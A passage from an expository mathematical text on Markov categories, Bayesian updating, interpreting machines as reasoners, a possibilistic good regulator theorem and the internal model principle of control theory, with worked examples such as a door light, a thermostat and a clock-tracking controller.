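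In both categories, the deterministic arrows are exactly the ordinary functions. In FinStoch, copying the output of f gives the pair (b, b) with probability f(b|a), and running f twice on a gives it with probability f(b|a)². These are equal only if f(b|a) is 0 or 1. In Rel⁺, if f(a) contains two different outputs b and b′, then running f twice on a can give (b, b′) but copying a single output cannot. So f is deterministic only if every f(a) has exactly one member.

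### Bayes' rule

Learning from evidence means reversing a process. We know how the hidden state produces a sensor value, and we want to infer the hidden state from the sensor value. Let p: I → Z be the prior belief about the hidden state, and let g: Z → S be the process that produces the sensor value. A Bayesian inverse of g is an arrow g†: S → Z for which two diagrams are equal.

1. In the first diagram, p produces a hidden state, and a black dot copies it. One copy leaves the diagram, and the other goes through g and becomes a sensor value.
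2. In the second, p produces a hidden state, which goes through g and becomes a sensor value. A black dot copies the sensor value. One copy leaves the diagram, and the other goes through g† and becomes a hidden state.

Both diagrams produce a hidden state and a sensor value together. In FinStoch, they are equal if

p(z) g(s|z) = p(s) g†(z|s) for all z and s,

where p(s), the overall probability of the sensor value s, is the sum of p(z) g(s|z) over all z. Dividing by p(s) gives the usual form of Bayes' rule.

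For example, suppose a room is cold or warm with probability 1/2 each, and a sensor gives the right reading, L for cold and H for warm, 80% of the time. The probability that the room is cold and the sensor gives L is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that it is warm and the sensor gives L is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability of L is therefore 0.5, and the probability that the room is cold, given L, is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the room stays the same and a second, independent reading is also L, the probability that it is cold rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second reading is H, the probability returns to 0.5.

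In Rel⁺, the prior is a set p of possible states, and equating the two diagrams gives

g†(s) = {z ∈ p : s ∈ g(z)}

for every sensor value s that the prior allows. The reading strikes out the states that could not have produced it and leaves the rest. The 80% sensor can give either reading in either kind of room, so a reading of L strikes out nothing, and neither would a thousand more. A sensor that never gave L in a warm room would be more useful. One reading of L would then leave only "cold", although a reading of H would still leave both states.

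If a sensor value has zero probability under the prior, both sides of the equation are zero for that value whatever g† is, which is why subjectively impossible sensor values are exempt.

Bayesian inverses always exist in FinStoch and Rel⁺, but the laws of a Markov category do not guarantee them. Fritz therefore treats the existence of conditional distributions, which include Bayesian inverses, as an optional axiom. This axiom fails for Markov kernels between arbitrary measurable spaces, the most general setting for ordinary probability theory, but holds for kernels between standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets and the real numbers.

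### Storing a belief as a few numbers

A machine that learns from evidence needs a way to store its beliefs. A common solution is to choose a family of probability distributions, each specified by a few numbers, and store only those numbers. This works especially well if the belief stays in the same family after every observation, because the machine can then update the belief by changing only the stored numbers. Statisticians call such a family a conjugate prior.

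Let X be the set of possible stored values, and let ψ: X → Z give the belief that each one stands for. The family is a conjugate prior for g if there is a deterministic arrow u from X ⊗ S to X that satisfies

ψ(z|x) g(s|z) = P(s|x) ψ(z|u(x, s)).

Here P(s|x) is the probability of the sensor value s under the belief ψ(x). This is the equation for a Bayesian inverse, with ψ(x) as the prior and ψ(u(x, s)) as the belief after seeing s. Bart Jacobs wrote it as a string diagram, and Virgo, Biehl and McGregor started from his version.

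The standard example is a coin with an unknown probability z of heads. The stored value is a pair of positive whole numbers (i, j), which stands for the distribution Beta(i, j) over z, with density proportional to zⁱ⁻¹(1 − z)ʲ⁻¹. Beta(1, 1) has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so all values of z are equally likely.

Suppose that the first toss gives heads. We multiply the prior density, 1, by the probability of heads, z. Under the prior, the overall probability of heads is 1/2, so the new density is z ÷ 1/2 = 2z. This is the density of Beta(2,1). The average bias has gone from 1/2 to 2/3, and the machine only had to change (1,1) to (2,1). In general, heads adds 1 to i and tails adds 1 to j, because each toss multiplies the density by another factor of z or 1 − z. (Since z can take any value from 0 to 1, this example belongs to the category of standard Borel spaces, where integrals replace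 the sums of FinStoch.)

The 80% sensor needs just one whole number, k, the number of L readings so far minus the number of H readings. The probability that the room is cold is

ψ(cold|k) = 4ᵏ/(1 + 4ᵏ),

which is 0.5 for k = 0, 0.8 for k = 1 and about 0.94 for k = 2. The 4 appears because each L is four times as likely in a cold room as in a warm one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe the same machine for deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. The 4 then becomes a 3. (The formula printed in their paper gives probabilities that do not add up to 1.)

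### From machines to interpretations

An engineer who uses a conjugate prior starts with a statistical model and looks for a machine to carry out the updates. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor start with the machine and look for a model. Their definition has three parts:

- The machine has a set of states X, a set of inputs S and an update u from X ⊗ S to X.
- The hidden process κ: Z → Z ⊗ S is what the beliefs are about. At each step it takes the hidden state and produces a new hidden state and a sensor value.
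- The interpretation map ψ: X → Z gives each machine state a belief about the hidden state.

ψ and κ are the same kind of arrow, but κ describes how one event randomly leads to another, while ψ assigns a belief to each physical state. Nothing is sampled from ψ while the machine runs.

Here the hidden quantity can change at every step, whereas with a conjugate prior it stays fixed while evidence about it accumulates. Tracking a changing hidden quantity is called Bayesian filtering. The consistency equation is simpler for deterministic machines, and it again sets two diagrams equal.

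1. In the first, the machine's state x goes through ψ, and the result goes through κ. The outputs are a new hidden state and a sensor value.
2. In the second, a black dot copies x. One copy goes through ψ and κ as before, but the diagram deletes the new hidden state and keeps only the sensor value. Another dot copies the sensor value. One copy leaves the diagram. The other goes into u with the second copy of x, and the machine's new state goes through ψ to give a hidden state.

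In FinStoch the equation is

Σ ψ(z|x) κ(z′, s|z) = P(s|x) ψ(z′|u(x, s)),

where the sum is over z, and P(s|x) is again the probability of s according to the machine's present belief. The left side is what the machine should expect before the input arrives: the probability that the next hidden state is z′ and the sensor value is s. On the right, ψ(z′|u(x, s)) is the belief attributed to the machine after the input has changed its state. Dividing by P(s|x) shows that this belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives. An observer can therefore update the belief by calculation, or let the machine change state and look up its new belief, and must get the same answer both ways.

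A light beside a front door gives a small example. Each evening it receives a signal for the day's weather, *wet* or *dry*. It switches on after *wet* and off after *dry*. The weather each day is the same as on the previous day with probability 0.9. Take the following interpretation map, where the belief is about the weather on the day before that day's signal arrives:

ψ(wet|on) = 0.9, ψ(wet|off) = 0.1.

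Suppose the light is on in the morning. The probability that today and tomorrow are both wet is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is the left side of the equation for the signal *wet* and the next state *wet*. On the right, the signal *wet* has probability 0.9 and leaves the light on, which stands for a 0.9 probability of rain tomorrow, so the product is also 0.81. The other cases work the same way, so the interpretation is consistent. If we interpreted the light being on as certainty of rain, the equation would fail, because a wet day is not always followed by another wet day.

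The equation covers only one step, but Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that if a deterministic machine satisfies it, then after any sequence of inputs that the machine's initial belief allows, its belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the whole sequence.

They also give two quite different interpretations of the machine that counts heads and tails. After one toss of heads, its state is (2,1), which we can read as the belief Beta(2,1) about a coin that could have any bias. We can also interpret the state using only the difference between the counts, which is now 1. In this interpretation, the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and the state represents a 3/4 probability that it is the 75% coin.

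*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) later gave a more general account of why these structures exist. It derives filtering and conjugate priors from an adjunction, a systematic correspondence between arrows in two categories.

### Machines that behave at random

The full definition also allows the machine itself to be random. The consistency equation must then hold for every state the machine might enter after a given input. In the finite case, the probabilities of these transitions do not matter, as long as they are nonzero.

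This means that if the light ends up in the wrong state even once in a million evenings, it no longer has any consistent beliefs about this weather. After the signal *wet*, it may be on or off, so both states would have to stand for a 0.9 probability of rain. After *dry*, it may also be on or off, so both states would have to stand for a 0.1 probability of rain. No interpretation map can satisfy both requirements.

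More generally, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that if a finite machine can go from any state to any other after any input, its beliefs must be the same in every state. Real devices and organisms are noisy, so if we included every conceivable malfunction, few would satisfy the exact definition with informative beliefs. A one-in-a-million fault hardly affects how well the light indicates the weather, which suggests that the exact definition is too strict for physical systems. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference but do not give any.

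### Agents that act on their beliefs

So far the machine only watches. Biehl and Virgo extended the definition to machines that also act, using POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, consists of

- a set Z of hidden states, a set A of actions and a set S of sensor values;
- a process κ: Z ⊗ A → Z ⊗ S, which takes the hidden state and an action and produces a new hidden state and a sensor value;
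- a reward w(z, a), a number for each hidden state z and action a.

The aim is to choose actions so that the expected total reward is as large as possible, where later rewards count for less. Since the hidden state is unknown, the choice has to depend on the current belief b. The value V(b) of a belief is the best expected total reward starting from it, and satisfies the Bellman equation

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(z) w(z, a) + γ Σ P(s|b, a) V(b′) ].

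The first sum, over hidden states, is the expected immediate reward. The second, over sensor values, is the expected value of the next belief b′, which Bayes' rule determines from b, a and s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An action is optimal for b if it achieves the maximum.

A Moore machine with readout r has a consistent interpretation as a solution to the POMDP if it meets two conditions. First, its beliefs must satisfy the consistency equation, with an extra wire that carries the action r(x) into κ. Second, r(x) must be an optimal action for the belief ψ(x) in every state x. If only one action is possible, the first condition reduces to the earlier definition.

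Suppose the owner of the light beside the door takes an umbrella when the light is on and leaves it when the light is off. Let the reward be −1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, −5 for having none on a wet day, and 0 otherwise. The umbrella affects neither the weather nor the signals, so the best action is the one with the higher expected reward that day. When the light is on, the expected reward is −0.1 for taking the umbrella and −4.5 for leaving it. When the light is off, the expected reward is −0.9 for taking it and −0.5 for leaving it. Following the light gives the best action in both states, so the light solves this POMDP.

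The same is true if we replace the −5 with any number between −1/9 and −9. But at −20 the owner should always take the umbrella, so the light would be wrong whenever it was off. The rewards are part of the observer's interpretation, and the light itself receives none. Its behaviour rules out some goals but is consistent with a wide range of others.

In a harder case, actions affect both the hidden state and what the sensors reveal. Biehl and Virgo use a problem with two hidden states that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Their machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of one of the hidden states, and the optimal action changes when this number passes 0.1188.

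### What the general language adds

The consistency equation for filtering uses only boxes, wires, copying and deleting, so it has a meaning in any Markov category. It requires beliefs to change by Bayes' rule in FinStoch, and by the set-based rule for updating beliefs, without any forgetting, in Rel⁺. A single definition of what it is to interpret a machine as a reasoner therefore covers both cases.

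The same equation can still give very different results in the two cases. In Rel⁺, a wet or a dry day may follow any day, so the only consistent interpretation of the light is ψ(on) = ψ(off) = {wet, dry}. This interpretation does not depend on the light's state, because the state carries information about the weather only through the probabilities.

Proofs carry over too. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove their result about sequences of inputs by redrawing diagrams, so it holds for continuous quantities as well as finite sets. Fritz compares measure-theoretic probability to programming in machine code, and Markov categories to programming in a high-level language. *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) describes the approach as extending concepts such as independence, determinism and conditioning beyond their usual setting. Fritz's examples include a category whose arrows are linear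 functions with added Gaussian noise, which engineers often use to model sensors.

A proof this general can use only what the laws provide. Fritz notes that the laws contain nothing specifically about time, and he expects some details of the definitions to change. The laws also provide no way to say that one belief is vaguer than another. Virgo and colleagues' theorem depends on this comparison because the theorem allows an agent to forget.

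## The theorem in a Markov category, and the difficulty with probabilities

Virgo and colleagues expect their theorem to extend easily to possibilistic machines, whose steps may have several possible results. They call the extension to stochastic machines, where those results have probabilities, "not obvious". They don't write out either extension. The possibilistic version below translates their definitions and proof into Rel⁺ and is not a published theorem.

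### Machines with several possible next steps

An arrow of Rel⁺ gives each input a non-empty set of possible outputs. If the machines' functions become arrows of this kind, then

- r(x) is the set of actions the agent may take in state x;
- u(x, s) is the set of states the agent may enter from x after the sensor value s;
- e(y, a) is the set of pairs (y′, s) of next state and sensor value that the environment may produce from y after the action a.

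The string diagram for the coupled system stays the same. The system can go from (x, y) to (x′, y′) if, for some action a in r(x) and some sensor value s, (y′, s) is in e(y, a) and x′ is in u(x, s). A set R of pairs is forward-closed if every possible successor of a pair in R is also in R. As before, a regulating set is a non-empty, forward-closed subset of the good set.

Every possible successor must be in R. If one were enough, a thermostat that could keep the room within bounds only by luck would count as a good regulator.

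Suppose the thermostat's heater sometimes fails to light in state h, leaving the temperature unchanged, while cooling always works. If the good temperatures are 1 and 2, then {(h,1), (c,2)} is still a regulating set. From (h,1), the system goes to (c,2) if the heater lights and stays at (h,1) if it doesn't. From (c,2), it always goes to (h,1). The beliefs are again ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2}. The next reading after state h is unpredictable, but the belief about the present temperature is exact at every step.

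The rule for updating a belief changes by one symbol, because f(z, a) is now a set:

update(B, a, s) = {z′ ∈ Z : (z′, s) ∈ f(z, a) for some z ∈ B}.

A belief map ψ is consistent if update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′) for every x in X, every a in r(x), every s in S and every x′ in u(x, s).

Now take the real environment as the model and let ψ(x) be the set of environment states that R pairs with x. These statements are equivalent:

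1. For every (x, y) in R, every possible successor (x′, y′) is in R.
2. For every x, every y in ψ(x), every a in r(x), every (y′, s) in e(y, a) and every x′ in u(x, s), the state y′ is in ψ(x′).
3. For every x, every a in r(x), every s and every x′ in u(x, s), the set ψ(x′) contains each y′ for which (y′, s) is in e(y, a) for some y in ψ(x).
4. For every x, every a in r(x), every s and every x′ in u(x, s), update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′).

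The steps are the same as in the deterministic proof, with statement 3 grouping the possible successors by sensor value. So R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. The rest of the proof concerns only the sets R and G, so it doesn't change.

It makes no difference whether the imagined reasoner knows which action it took. The agent's next state depends on the action only through the sensor value, so the belief held in that state must cover the results of every action the agent might have taken.

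A possibilistic environment may produce any of its possible kinds of weather at each step, so the agent has to cope with every sequence. This is a stronger requirement than in a deterministic environment whose state includes all the future weather, where a regulating set can leave out the sequences that the agent can't cope with.

### Absurd beliefs

The machines fit into Rel⁺, but the belief map may not, because ψ(x) is empty whenever R contains no pair with agent state x. For the shellfish with regulating set {(open, in), (closed, out)}, ψ(dead) is empty. We can't replace it with a nonempty belief, because the belief has to lie within the goal set φ(dead), which is also empty.

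Removing *dead* from the set of agent states would replace this problem with another. An open shellfish dies after the sensor value *dry*, so without that state the update u would have no output for an open shellfish with this sensor value.

The belief map therefore belongs to Rel, the category of sets and all relations, including those that give some inputs no output. Rel has copying and deleting, but it does not satisfy the law that running a process and then deleting its output is the same as deleting its input. Deleting the state *dead* directly gives {∗}, where ∗ is the only element of the unit object I. But ψ relates *dead* to no environment state, so applying ψ first and then deleting gives the empty set.

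*Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) develops a framework for processes that may fail to give an output. The framework keeps copying and deleting but does not require every arrow to satisfy the deletion law. Arrows that do satisfy it are called total. In Rel, the total arrows are exactly the arrows of Rel⁺, so the machines are total, but the belief map need not be.

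They do require every process with two outputs to have a conditional. This means that we can produce one output first, and then produce the other from the input and the first output, without changing the joint result. (They also require this of Markov categories, unlike Fritz.)

Updating a belief is an example. A belief and an action determine which pairs of sensor value and next state are possible. The conditional takes a sensor value and returns the next states that can occur with it. If the belief rules out that sensor value, a conditional in Rel⁺ must still return a non-empty set, which we can choose arbitrarily. In Rel it can return the empty set, as the definition of update does.

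Partial processes are also useful for ordinary probability, as Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński show with a well-known puzzle. Three prisoners, A, B and C, are on death row, and the governor has pardoned one of them at random. A asks the warden to name a prisoner who will be executed. The warden does not lie and never names A, and chooses at random between B and C if A has the pardon. There are four possible cases:

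| Prisoner named | Prisoner pardoned | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | 1/6 |
| C | B | 1/3 |
| B | C | 1/3 |

The warden names B, so we remove the cases in which the warden names C. This leaves probability 1/6 that A is pardoned and 1/3 that C is. These add up to 1/2, so this step can't be expressed in FinStoch, where probabilities must add up to 1. It can be expressed in a partial Markov category, where the total may be less than 1. Dividing both probabilities by 1/2 then gives A a 1/3 chance of a pardon and C a 2/3 chance.

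In Rel, updating only involves striking out cases, because there are no numbers to rescale. If no cases remain, the result is the absurd belief. With probabilities, rescaling would then require dividing by a total of 0, which is impossible.

### An order for forgetting

A further problem is that Baltieri and colleagues state their consistency condition as an equation between two diagrams, but an agent that may forget needs only an inclusion. To express an inclusion, we need an order on arrows as well as equations between them.

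Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025) show in *Order in Partial Markov Categories* that every partial Markov category already has an order on its arrows. For two arrows f and g from X to Y, they write f ⊑ g if f is the same as g followed by a test that may reject some results. The test can use both the input and the output of g, so it is an arrow from Y ⊗ X to I. They prove that composition respects this order, so if we replace one box in a diagram with a larger one, the whole diagram becomes larger or stays the same.

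The order takes a familiar form in several categories:

| Category | Meaning of f ⊑ g |
|---|---|
| Sets and relations | f(x) ⊆ g(x) for every x |
| Sets and partial functions | f agrees with g wherever f is defined |
| Finite sets and tables of probabilities with totals of at most 1 | f(y ∣ x) ≤ g(y ∣ x) for every x and y |
| FinStoch | f = g |

In a Markov category, the deletion law makes deletion the only arrow from any object to I. The only test is then one that accepts everything, so f ⊑ g holds only if f = g. This applies to both Rel⁺ and FinStoch. Moving from Rel⁺ to Rel therefore allows absurd beliefs and also provides the inclusion that forgetting requires.

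Partial Markov categories have another order, called restriction, but it would not work here. In Rel, f is a restriction of g if, for each input, f gives either all of g's outputs or none. Di Lavore and colleagues give the example of a relation that sends 1 only to 2, which is included in the relation that sends 1 to both 2 and 3 but is not a restriction of it. An agent that forgets may need to readmit a single possibility, so the theorem has to be stated with inclusion.

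With this order we can state the consistency condition as a comparison of two diagrams, here with the real environment as the model.

1. In the first, a black dot copies the agent's state x, and one copy goes through ψ to give an environment state. The coupled system then takes one step from this pair. The outputs are the sensor value s, the agent's new state x′ and the environment's new state y′.
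2. The second begins in the same way but deletes y′. A black dot copies x′, and one copy goes through ψ to give an environment state, which replaces y′ as the third output.

The belief map is consistent exactly when the first diagram is included in the second (written ⊑). For a given s and x′, the second diagram can output any state in ψ(x′), so the inclusion holds exactly when ψ(x′) contains every y′ that can occur with s and x′. This is statement 2 of the proof. The condition on the agent's goal becomes ψ ⊑ φ, and the remaining condition is that ψ gives an output for at least one agent state.

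### Staying in the good set with probability 1

The possibilistic theorem already covers some stochastic systems. Given finite machines with probabilities, we can call an outcome possible if its probability is greater than 0, and ignore the exact values. We get the same result whether we do this before or after coupling the machines. The probability of a route through several steps is the product of the steps' probabilities, so a route is possible exactly when every step is. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the routes to it, so an outcome is possible exactly when at least one route is.

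From a given starting pair, the stochastic system stays in G forever with probability 1 exactly when that pair belongs to a regulating set of the possibilistic system.

One direction is immediate. If the pair is in a regulating set R, every successor with positive probability is also in R, so the system stays in R with probability 1 for any number of steps, and hence forever.

For the other direction, let R contain every pair from which the system stays in G forever with probability 1. Suppose a pair in R could lead, with probability p > 0, to a pair outside R. From that second pair, the system would have some probability q > 0 of leaving G. From the first pair, it would then leave G with probability at least pq, which contradicts the first pair being in R. So R is forward-closed, and it lies inside G.

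For example, if the thermostat's heater lights 90% of the time, the room still stays at 1 or 2 with probability 1 when started from (h,1). The theorem gives the same beliefs as before, {1} and {2}, and would do so for any probability of lighting strictly between 0 and 1.

This method relies on individual outcomes having positive probability. If a disturbance has a Gaussian distribution, each value has probability 0, although one of them occurs. A continuous version would need another way to decide which outcomes to ignore.

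### A good regulator with no Bayesian beliefs about its environment

In the cases above, the theorem gives sets of environment states. A very small example shows that, even when the agent never fails, it can be impossible to assign weights to the members of each set so that the resulting probability distributions change by Bayes' rule.

The environment alternates between states 0 and 1, both of which are good, and the sensor reports the new state. The agent has one state and one action. The only regulating set contains both pairs of agent and environment states, and the agent's only belief is {0,1}. After the sensor value 1, correct reasoning leaves {1}, but the agent may forget this and return to {0,1} because {1} ⊆ {0,1}. The same holds after the sensor value 0, so the belief map is consistent.

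Now suppose that the agent's belief gives each state probability 1/2. Before the reading, the probability that the new state and the sensor value are both 1 is 1/2. After a sensor reading of 1, Bayes' rule requires certainty that the state is 1. But the agent has only one state, which still stands for the original belief, so the consistency equation fails.

No other weights work either. If the agent gives state 0 any positive probability, it must allow for the reading 1, after which Bayes' rule gives state 0 probability zero. If it is certain of state 1, it expects the reading 0, after which it should be certain of state 0. So this agent always succeeds, but no probabilistic interpretation of it that uses its actual environment as the model is consistent.

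The thermostat's vaguer beliefs, {0,1} and {2,3}, raise a similar difficulty. In the room with the reliable heater, Bayes' rule cannot hold if all four temperatures have positive probability in their respective states. Suppose state h gives temperature 0 a positive probability. Heating from 0 can then produce the reading L, after which Bayes' rule requires certainty that the temperature is 1. But the thermostat is back in state h, which still gives 0 a positive probability. The same argument rules out temperature 3 in state c, because cooling from 3 leads to 2 and the reading H. The only probabilities that satisfy Bayes' rule make temperature 1 certain in state h and temperature 2 certain in state c, which gives the exact beliefs again.

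Probabilities don't allow forgetting because of the order on arrows. Every row of a table adds up to 1, so if one table is at most another in every entry, the two tables are equal. Allowing beliefs with totals below 1 doesn't restore forgetting. Suppose we require the first diagram above to be at most the second in every entry. For each s and x′, summing over environment states gives P(s, x′ ∣ x) on the left and P(s, x′ ∣ x) times the total of the belief ψ(x′) on the right. That total is at most 1, so whenever P(s, x′ ∣ x) is positive, the total must be exactly 1 and every entry must match, which gives Bayes' rule again.

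A different order might work better, but it would have to depend on more than which states have positive probability. If we called one distribution vaguer than another whenever it allowed more states, then giving two states probability one half each would count as vaguer than being certain of one of them, and the alternating example would satisfy the consistency condition. But the condition would then not depend on the weights, and the theorem would again be the possibilistic one.

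Leaving the sensor value out of the two diagrams also makes the alternating example pass, because both diagrams then give each new state probability 1/2. In the possibilistic version, this omission changes nothing, because a set contains each of several others exactly when it contains their union. With probabilities, it replaces a separate condition for each reading with a single condition on the average over readings. An agent could then satisfy the equation while ignoring evidence that should have changed its belief.

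An observer can still choose another model. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor point out that every machine has an interpretation if the model has no hidden quantity to learn about. For instance, we could interpret the agent as believing that its sensor values are independent coin tosses. Virgo and colleagues' good regulator theorem is stronger because it allows the actual environment to be the model.

### Success most of the time

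The definition of a good regulator is also difficult to apply to stochastic systems. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 chance of remaining in the good set at each step. Its chance of remaining there for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. The agent does not stay within any set of good pairs forever, so it has no regulating set.

Even a very reliable device can fail this test. Take the correctly wired thermostat in its original room, with good temperatures 0 to 3, and suppose that after each reading it has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the wrong state. From (h,1), two faults in a row make it heat the room to 4. If each step takes a minute, this happens about once in four million years. The deletion procedure still removes all eight good pairs, because each can lead to such a failure. The thermostat with reversed wiring and no faults still counts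 as a good regulator for this range, because it can keep the room at 0 forever.

The proof requires the consistency condition to hold for each sensor value separately, so it is not enough for a set V to be nearly closed, meaning that from every pair in V, the system has at least a 0.99 chance of being in V at the next step. Near closure guarantees only that a true belief is followed by another true belief with probability at least 0.99.

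Suppose an agent with a single state believes its environment is safe. With probability 0.99, the environment remains safe at the next step and the sensor gives L. Otherwise, the environment becomes unsafe and the sensor gives H. The belief has a 0.99 chance of being true after the step, but it is certainly false if the reading is H. By contrast, anything that has probability 1 before a reading still has probability 1 after any reading that can occur. The possibilistic proof uses this fact when it sorts the successors by sensor value.

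A theorem about imperfect regulators would therefore need a measure of success and a matching standard for approximately correct beliefs. Biehl and Virgo's definition for POMDPs uses expected reward as its measure of success, but it requires optimal actions and exact Bayesian beliefs, which the possibilistic theorem does not.

### Bayesian updating as determinisation

*Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) provides one part of a more general theory. It derives Bayesian belief updating from a standard computer science construction that turns machines with uncertain behaviour into deterministic ones.

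The oldest form of this construction applies to a machine that can have several next states for each input. We replace it with a deterministic machine whose states are sets of the original states. Given an input, the next set contains every state the original machine could move to from any state in the current set. The general form replaces these sets with other kinds of uncertainty, each described by a monad. A monad T gives, for every set X, a set T(X) of uncertain versions of its elements, such as the set of all probability distributions over X. It also has rules for treating a definite element as an uncertain one and for merging uncertainty about uncertainty into a single layer.

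This construction doesn't produce Bayesian updating for stochastic Moore machines. If we treat the alternating environment as a Moore machine and start with probability 1/2 for each state, the probabilities remain 1/2 at every step, which is correct for predicting the current output without having seen earlier ones. But someone who has seen a single output should be certain of all later ones.

Baltieri and Virgo obtain the second kind of prediction with Mealy machines, in which each step produces an output and a next state jointly. For the alternating environment, the joint distribution assigns probability 1/2 to (0,0) and 1/2 to (1,1). They rewrite it as a distribution over outputs and, for each output that can occur, a distribution over next states. Here each output has probability 1/2 and determines the next state. The determinised machine then moves to the belief that matches the output.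 For probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, they prove that this procedure is the construction Virgo had earlier called unifilarisation, in which beliefs change by Bayesian filtering.

The rewriting step needs what they call a monad with support. For each p in T(X), the monad must specify a subset of X called the support of p, which for a distribution consists of the elements with positive probability. Every joint element of T(X × Y) must then correspond to exactly one choice of

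- an element p of T(X);
- an element of T(Y) for each x in the support of p.

Probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes meet this requirement, and so do non-empty subsets, whether or not they are required to be finite. In both cases, the belief after an observation is defined only for observations that can occur.

The ordinary powerset, which includes the empty set, does not meet this condition in the obvious way. If X and Y have one element each, X × Y has two subsets, the empty one and the whole set. But there are three ways to choose a subset of X and then, if it is nonempty, a subset of Y. We can choose the empty subset of X, or the whole of X with either subset of Y. The empty subset of X × Y therefore has two descriptions. If we exclude empty sets, only one possibility remains in each case.

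This gives a single account of how an ideal reasoner updates both probabilistic and possibilistic beliefs. It covers the left-hand side of the theorem's consistency condition, which is the belief that correct reasoning leaves after a possible observation. It doesn't supply the inclusion that lets a real agent believe something vaguer. It also doesn't cover the theorem's absurd beliefs, since they require the empty set.

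Baltieri and Virgo's construction also starts from the environment and builds a reasoner with a state for every possible belief. Virgo and colleagues' theorem instead starts from a given agent, which may have only one or two states, and concerns whether those states can stand for adequate beliefs. In the alternating environment, for example, an ideal reasoner that starts by giving 0 and 1 probability one half each also needs states for certainty of 0 and certainty of 1, while the agent in the example has a single state for all three beliefs.

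The construction has no good set or other measure of success, and its treatment of probability does not yet cover continuous quantities. Baltieri and Virgo remark that there seems to be no useful notion of support for all stochastic processes between standard Borel spaces. As of December 2026, no stochastic version of the good regulator theorem for embodied agents appears to have been published.

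## When a controller's internal model is also a belief

Earlier in 2025, the same four researchers (Baltieri and colleagues) used the Markov category Rel⁺ to prove a companion to the theorem for embodied agents. They start from the internal model principle, a family of results in control theory, and prove that a model in the control theorist's sense always yields possibilistic beliefs that change by Bayes' rule. The agent is a controller, and "model" at first means something close to what Conant and Ashby meant by it.

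### The internal model principle

The internal model principle grew out of work on linear systems in the 1970s. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham studied controllers that remove error completely and keep doing so after moderate changes in the machine they control. They concluded that such a controller must measure the variable it regulates and contain a copy of the dynamics that produce the outside signals, as Bin, Huang and colleagues recount in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (2021).

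Suppose a car loses speed d to a hill and regains speed c from extra throttle, leaving an error of d − c. If d = 8 and c is always three times the error, the error is 2, because 8 − 3 × 2 = 2. If c is seven times the error, the error is 1. A larger multiple reduces the error but never brings it to 0.

Now suppose the controller instead adds half of the present error to c at every step. If c starts at 0, the error is 8, then 4, 2, 1 and so on towards 0. With no error left, c would stay at 8 by itself, just as the hill's steepness stays constant, so the controller contains a copy of the hill's dynamics. Engineers call a component that accumulates error in this way an integrator. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that can produce the same wave.

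*Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (Hepburn and Wonham, 1984) extended the principle to nonlinear systems. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restated it with ordinary sets and functions, the setting Baltieri and colleagues also use.

### Environment, plant and controller

Baltieri and colleagues divide the world into three parts, which all change at the same time:

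- The environment produces the disturbances. Its next state depends only on its present state.
- The plant is the thing under control. Its next state depends on its own state and on those of the environment and the controller.
- The controller's next state depends on its own state and the plant's.

The environment does not have to be a physical object. Wonham once called it a "convenient fiction" that lets a designer specify which disturbances the controller must cancel.

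For example, let the environment be a clock with six states, 0 to 5, that advances by one at each step and returns to 0 after 5. The controller is a counter with states 0, 1 and 2. The plant is a needle that should stay at 0 but can also be at 1 or 2. If the needle is at 0, its next position is the clock's state minus the counter's, modulo 3. Otherwise, a spring returns it to 0. The counter advances by one plus the needle's position, modulo 3.

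Suppose the clock starts at 2 and the counter at 0.

| Step | Clock | Needle | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counter starts two places behind, so the needle moves to 2. At the next step the counter therefore advances three places, which brings it back to where it was and in line with the clock. From then on the needle stays at 0. The same happens within three steps from any of the 54 possible starting states.

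### The definition of a model

The watch with only a minute hand illustrated Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a model, in which a map μ from the states of a system X to those of its model M respects the dynamics. For systems with inputs, a second map, ν, sends each input i that X receives in state x to an input ν(x, i) of M. The two maps must satisfy

μ(next(x, i)) = next(μ(x), ν(x, i)),

where "next" on the left is the update of X and "next" on the right is the update of M. The map μ must also be surjective, meaning that it reaches every state of M, and for each x the map ν must reach every input of M.

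If X runs without input, ν has nothing to map to different inputs of M, so M must run without input too. The condition then reduces to μ(next(x)) = next(μ(x)).

The three-state counter, when it simply counts, is a model of the six-state clock. The map μ sends each clock state to its remainder after division by 3, so 0 and 3 go to 0, 1 and 4 go to 1, and 2 and 5 go to 2. Advancing the clock and then taking the remainder gives the same result as taking the remainder and then advancing the counter. A four-state counter could not model this clock, because six steps return the clock to its starting state but leave the counter two places further on.

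### Four assumptions and two theorems

Baltieri and colleagues separate the assumptions behind Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle:

1. Three-part set-up: the system consists of an environment, a plant and a controller, connected as above.
2. Regulation from every start: whatever state the full system starts in, it eventually enters a set of on-target states and never leaves. Call this the attracting set.
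3. Running without input: inside the attracting set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. One full state for each environment state: inside the attracting set, each environment state occurs with exactly one plant state and one controller state.

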